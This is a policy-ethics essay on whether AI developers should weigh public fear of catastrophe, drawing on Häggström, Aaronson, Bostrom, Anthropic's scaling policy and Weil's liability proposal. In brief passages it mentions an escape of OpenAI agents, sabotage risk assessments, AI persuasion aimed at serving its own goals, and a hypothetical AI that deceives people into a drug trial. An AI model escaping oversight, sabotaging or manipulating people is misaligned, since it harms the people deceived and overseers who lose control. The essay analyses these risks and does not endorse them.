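Neither the European nor the Californian law requires developers to weigh what people lose by living with the chance of a catastrophe. Häggström uses an example to address the moral question of whether they should. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström thinks anyone sane would refuse. In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, he compared the driver to Sam Altman, who had to decide whether to release it.

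Häggström lists three differences between the taxi driver and an AI developer. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe, the stakes are eight billion lives instead of four, and the driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström thinks all three strengthen a developer's duty of restraint. But as he acknowledges, an AI model may also do far more good than saving five minutes, so the difference in stakes doesn't only favor restraint. The taxi example shows that a trivial benefit can't justify a 1 percent chance of death, but it doesn't show what risk a large benefit could justify.

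Suppose the driver jumps without asking and lands safely. Two of his passengers were terrified for a few seconds, and the third slept through it. If all four people in the car had another 40 years to live, the expected loss from the jump was 1.6 years of life (1 percent of 160), which is far worse than a few seconds of terror. A good driver would refuse because of the risk of a crash and would hardly need to consider the fear. But fear of AI lasts much longer and affects far more people, so it might matter more.

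### How much risk to accept

A rule against any chance of catastrophe would forbid everything. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global disaster, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He wouldn't object to GPT-5 if it had one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of ending civilisation, so the limit on acceptable risk must lie somewhere above that.

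The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named this limit the *Faust parameter* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. *Should GPT exist?* defines it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson confessed that his own might be as high as 2 percent. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but gave a similar figure, about 2 percent, for the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race had a similar or better chance of playing a central part in saving humanity.

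Häggström uses the term for the extinction risk that someone would accept from AI development as a whole, and he warns against applying it to one release at a time. If every release had an independent 2 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which first falls below half at the 35th release, to 49.3 percent. Several companies each release several models a year, so 35 releases might not take long.

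Independence is a strong assumption. If the main danger is a flaw that all such systems share, then surviving ten releases is some evidence that the flaw isn't there. But later systems may be more capable and more dangerous than earlier ones. The warning stands either way, because Aaronson's 2 percent was the total risk he would accept in exchange for everything humanity might learn, rather than the risk he would accept for each new product. Keeping the total over 35 releases to 2 percent would mean allowing each only about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700.

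Häggström gives no figure for his own Faust parameter but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. Before a release, he puts the burden on developers to show that the risk is small.

A Faust parameter can't settle whether the present loss matters, because it doesn't account for how people feel. Two systems with the same risk get the same verdict even if the public is terrified of one and has never heard of the other. The Manhattan Project is an extreme case. Häggström recalls that some of its physicists considered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely but recommended more work, and the test went ahead in July 1945. Ignition turned out to be impossible. Since almost nobody knew about the worry, there was almost no fear to count, and any objection to the test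 had to rest on the risk itself.

### Adding the fear to the sum

The AI figures here are invented to show how the comparison works. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". If each of those people had another 40 years to live, the expected loss is 320,000 years of life.

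Now suppose that 400 million people, one in twenty, are afraid, and that each year the fear costs each of them a thousandth of a year's well-being. A thousandth of a year is just under nine hours. So a person in this position would give up about nine hours of ordinary life every year to be rid of the fear. Together these people lose 400,000 years' worth of well-being annually, which is more than the expected loss from the catastrophe. The balance changes quickly as the risk rises:

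| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Expected years of life lost | One year's fear, as a share of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 320,000 | 125% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 3.2 million | 12.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 32 million | 1.25% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 3.2 billion | 0.0125% |

At a 1 percent risk, the fear hardly matters, because it would have to take nearly five months of well-being from every person on Earth to equal the expected loss.

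Whether the fear changes a decision also depends on the benefits. Suppose the one-in-a-million system would give everyone alive an extra half-hour of life, or about 456,000 years in total. That is more than the expected loss from the risk alone, so releasing the system would be right if we counted only the risk. Adding a year of fear raises the loss to 720,000 years, which is more than the benefit. But if the system gave everyone a full hour, the benefit would be about 913,000 years, and releasing it would be right whether or not we counted the fear. At a 1 percent risk, the fear could change the decision only if the benefits fell between 3.2 billion and 3.2004 billion years. So the present loss can change a decision mainly when the risk is small, and even then only if the benefits are modest too.

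Counting future generations makes the fear matter even less. Häggström mentions an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on this planet. If each of them counted as 40 years of life, the fear would outweigh the expected loss only at risks below about one in a trillion. Häggström has some sympathy for this way of counting but considers it unnecessary when the people in danger include the reader and everyone she loves.

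Another doubt about the sum, whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, makes the fear matter more. Decision theorists have long argued over this problem, which goes back to Pascal's wager on the existence of God. Because of this doubt, Häggström does not treat 8,000 expected deaths as proof that a release is wrong. But people are already feeling the fear, so someone who ignored all one-in-a-million dangers would still have to account for the 400,000 years.

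This gives the fear most influence on the decision when the danger is smallest, which is awkward because that is also when people have least reason to be afraid. Many of them would be like Dina, the healthy woman who was convinced that her heart was failing. Aaronson gives nuclear power as a warning. He thinks the activists who fought it in the 1970s and 1980s helped to cause today's climate crisis by forcing the world to burn more fossil fuel. He probably overstates their influence, but giving way to fear certainly has drawbacks.

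The decision should also count the harm of withholding the system. An official who fully counts both people's fear of a reactor and the deaths from coal smoke may still approve the reactor. If a fear rests on a mistake, a good explanation might remove most of it and do much less harm than withholding a useful system. In that case, the fear is mainly a reason to explain, and only the fear that would remain after the explanation counts against the release. A lot of fear may remain if people don't trust whoever is explaining.

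### Counting the danger twice

One objection to counting the present loss separately is that the expected deaths already represent the danger, so adding an entry for living in danger counts it twice. This is a good objection to an entry for Lena, who is exposed to the danger but never thinks about it. She lacks fact-relative security, but that is just her chance of staying alive, which is already in the sum.

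The objection fails for Omar's sleepless nights. His lost sleep is separate from the remaining years a catastrophe would take from him, because either loss could happen without the other. We can tell the two kinds of loss apart by asking what would change if everyone forgot about the danger while the danger stayed the same. The fear, the needless precautions and the abandoned plans would all disappear, but the expected deaths would not change.

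Someone who thinks that safety is good in itself may still want an entry for Lena. Suppose they set it at a tenth of the expected loss of life. A one-in-a-million risk then counts as a loss of 352,000 years instead of 320,000, and a 1 percent risk as 3.52 billion instead of 3.2 billion. This is the same as treating every death as 10 percent worse. Unlike the fear, this entry grows in proportion to the risk, so it makes a developer slightly more cautious about every release. Whether to include it is a question about how bad it is to risk a life, and people can argue about that more clearly if nobody presents it as an additional loss.

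Fear does overlap with some other entries, though. If a regulator priced the deaths by asking people what they would pay to avoid the risk, their answers may already include their dread. If Omar is unhappy because he has given up having children, his unhappiness and the loss of the family he wanted are partly the same loss.

### When a whole industry causes the fear

The numerical example was unfair in attributing the fear of 400 million people to a single release. Most people who fear AI are presumably afraid of the technology in general and would still be afraid if one company withheld one model. If the loss were divided equally among 35 releases, each would account for about 11,400 years' worth of well-being annually, which is less than 4 percent of the 320,000 years at stake in a one-in-a-million risk.

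The effect of a single release may be smaller still. Even the escape of OpenAI's agents and the warnings from Anthropic's staff in 2026 barely changed what Americans told pollsters about AI's effects. Those polls may have missed a rise in the fear of extinction, but a product launch would probably change opinion less than those events did.

This is a reason to count the fear at the level of the industry, not to leave it out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, argues that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", which depends on several developers. If the danger should be measured that way, so should the fear. A government writing rules for every developer would have to consider all 400,000 years, along with the risks and benefits of the whole industry.

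Read this way, the table compares the industry's total risk with one year of the fear it causes. People who think the risk is very small have the most reason to include the fear. At Häggström's double-digit percentages, the fear is negligible by comparison. The lowest forecast that Saeri and colleagues cite is 0.01 percent by 2030. If such an event killed 800 million people, the threshold in one of the forecasting tournaments, the expected loss would be 3.2 million years of life, and four years of fear would come to half as much.

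Anthropic also uses the industry-wide view to explain why it no longer promises to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors do. The company argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. It says this has not happened so far. By the same reasoning, a pause by one company might do little to calm the public. Häggström thinks "if we don't do it, someone else will" helps explain why companies race, but he denies that it excuses them. He compares this reasoning to always choosing the selfish move in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do worse if neither cooperates than if both do.

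### Hope as a matching benefit

AI also gives people hope. If a developer must count the fear of dying in a catastrophe, it can fairly ask to count the hope of a cure for cancer. A defender of the Risk Harm Thesis could go further and say that the chance of a cure is itself a benefit, even for people who don't know about it.

Bostrom (2026) makes the most developed case for how much people stand to gain, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades. He considers only people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. He calculates that their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years if superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Launching it immediately,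 with a probability *x* of killing everyone, therefore raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This figure concerns life expectancy and is not a Faust parameter. Bostrom also considers people who care less about distant years, or who value an extra decade less when they already have centuries to live. He lets the risk fall as safety research advances. In many of these models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

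The 97 percent figure also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33 percent. By the same arithmetic, an ordinary release that added one day to the average life would justify a risk of at most about 1 in 14,600.

Bostrom has no separate term for present fear or hope, but his more general formula allows for quality of life. If *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> measure how good life is before and after, then an immediate launch is worthwhile for any extinction risk below

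1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>).

Lowering *q*<sub>0</sub> to include the fear would perversely make the formula permit a higher risk, because people whose lives are worse now have less to lose. Reducing *q*<sub>0</sub> by a thousandth raises the limit only from 97.143 percent to 97.146 percent, but a company could still improve its case for launching by frightening people.

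People are afraid of the launch, so it is a mistake to count their fear as part of life without superintelligence. If everyone abandoned the plan for good, they could stop being afraid. A permanent halt should therefore go into the formula with life at its normal quality. During a delay, though, people may stay afraid for as long as a launch is still coming. For someone who counts the fear, this is a disadvantage of waiting, to be weighed against whatever safety the extra time adds.

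Hope should count on the same terms as fear. Bostrom lists "lowered hopes for the future" among the ways a pause could do harm, and anyone who counts lost hope against pausing should also count fear against going ahead. Counting hope carries the same risk of double counting as counting fear, since the expected benefits already include the cures people hope for.

The hope and fear probably don't cancel out at present, at least in the United States, where about half of adults tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited about AI. But such polls don't measure how strongly people feel, and a total would hide who is hopeful and who is afraid. The same announcement might give a patient with an incurable disease a great deal of hope and keep a healthy student awake with worry. Bostrom observes that the old and the sick generally have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy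 do.

If Bostrom's figures are right, neither fear nor hope can affect the decision. At a 1 percent risk, an immediate launch would add an average of 1,346 years to each person's life expectancy, and nine hours of fear or hope a year is trivial by comparison. As with future generations, the stakes are so large that the present loss barely changes the total.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that Bostrom's models leave out things that matter more, including future generations and most of what people actually want. He expects that almost nobody, if asked, would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which he thinks would require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. His guess about people's answers is untested,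 but if it is right, the life-expectancy calculation is a poor guide to what the patients in Bostrom's analogy would choose.

### What developers say they weigh

Anthropic says in its policy that it aims to ensure "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" from the perspective of the world at large. It also promises to publish regular Risk Reports explaining whether its models' benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying them. Read literally, "costs" could include fear, lost sleep and abandoned plans.

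The thresholds in the policy are narrower and concern four abilities: helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, helping expert teams to make new ones, carrying out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and automating or greatly speeding up research in fields such as AI itself. For each, Anthropic sets out the protections it plans and the stronger case for safety that it thinks the whole industry should have to make. None of the thresholds depends on how many people are afraid. But Anthropic says that the policy covers only catastrophic risks and that it deals with other concerns elsewhere, so the omission doesn't show that the company ignores public anxiety.

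OpenAI began with a similar design. According to Häggström, the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. The highest of the four ratings became the model's overall rating. The framework included persuasion because a system might manipulate people into serving its goals, not because it might distress them.

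Frameworks of this kind have no obvious place for a small loss spread over hundreds of millions of people. A company that asks only whether any one danger is severe enough to require protections never adds up the smaller losses. Leaving them out is sensible if the risk of catastrophe is as large as Häggström thinks, since the fear would make almost no difference to the total. It is harder to defend if the company believes its systems are nearly safe, because the fear might then be one of the larger losses caused by releasing them.

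The same frameworks guide decisions to withhold a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The reason for pausing was the danger from the models, not the public's fear of them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and clarified in version 3.1 that April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. That would allow a pause to calm the public, although Anthropic doesn't give that as a reason.

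The company's account of a decision in February 2026 shows the same priorities. The company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that this possibility was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. A careful reader of that report might be reassured that someone had checked or alarmed by the remaining uncertainty.

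A pause could have the same double effect, confirming that the company considers the danger real but also showing that it is prepared to act. Hickman and colleagues found that young people's distress about the climate was correlated with a belief that governments were responding badly. This suggests that a convincing pause might relieve more fear than it caused, though nobody has tested this for AI.

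### What each view asks of a developer

On the view that safety is good in itself, a developer has to lower the risk, because reassuring the public without reducing the danger leaves people no better off. If people's assurance depends on institutions that can cope with trouble, as Waldron's account suggests, the developer should also help outsiders find and contain dangerous systems. Scheffler's argument gives special weight to extinction because, unlike a disaster with survivors, it would leave no one to carry on people's projects.

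Herington's view adds a duty to inform people accurately without frightening them more than necessary. Saying only that AI may kill everyone does this badly. An estimate is more useful if it comes with a time period, the reasons behind it, and an account of what would make the developer stop. Herington's view also doesn't excuse developers from reducing the danger, since they have to decide whether to deploy before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will come.

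People who regard exposure as domination want control over the risk, and they would not accept a favourable balance of benefits and harms in its place. By this standard, a company's freedom to pause is worth less to the public than a commitment to pause that someone else can enforce. Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports is a step in the right direction, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's governance, has had to approve the choice. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must justify their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

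Compensation would be more practical for fear than for risk. If a year of well-being were worth 100,000 dollars, another invented figure, each of the 400 million frightened people in the example would be due 100 dollars a year, and the industry would owe 40 billion. That is far less than the 80 trillion dollars it could owe in damages for a 1 percent risk of death. But it would be hard to find out who was really afraid, since anyone could claim to be.

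In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different way to make developers pay for risk. He points out that when a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer took the usual precautions, not whether it should have released the system at all. He would therefore make developers liable for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful, as the law already does with people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

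No court could collect damages after an extinction, so Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and also for risking something far worse, because a system that deceives people in a drug trial might have deceived them when more was at stake.

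As Weil recognises, this works only if near misses are common. If there were a thousand for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a disaster a thousand times larger than anyone could insure, but if there were ten, the limit would be ten times. The money would go to people whom a system had injured, so Omar and Lena would receive nothing, though both would be safer if the threat of damages made developers more careful.

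Someone who thinks that exposure is neither a harm nor a wrong, and that the fear is too slight to matter, will not count a present loss, but she will still count the expected deaths. If the risk is 1 percent, she and Herington will agree about almost every release, because the expected deaths outweigh every other cost. They are more likely to disagree about a system that is almost certainly safe but widely feared. She would release it. On Herington's view, the developer should first find out how much of the fear an honest explanation could remove, and whether the system's benefits are worth the fear that remains.
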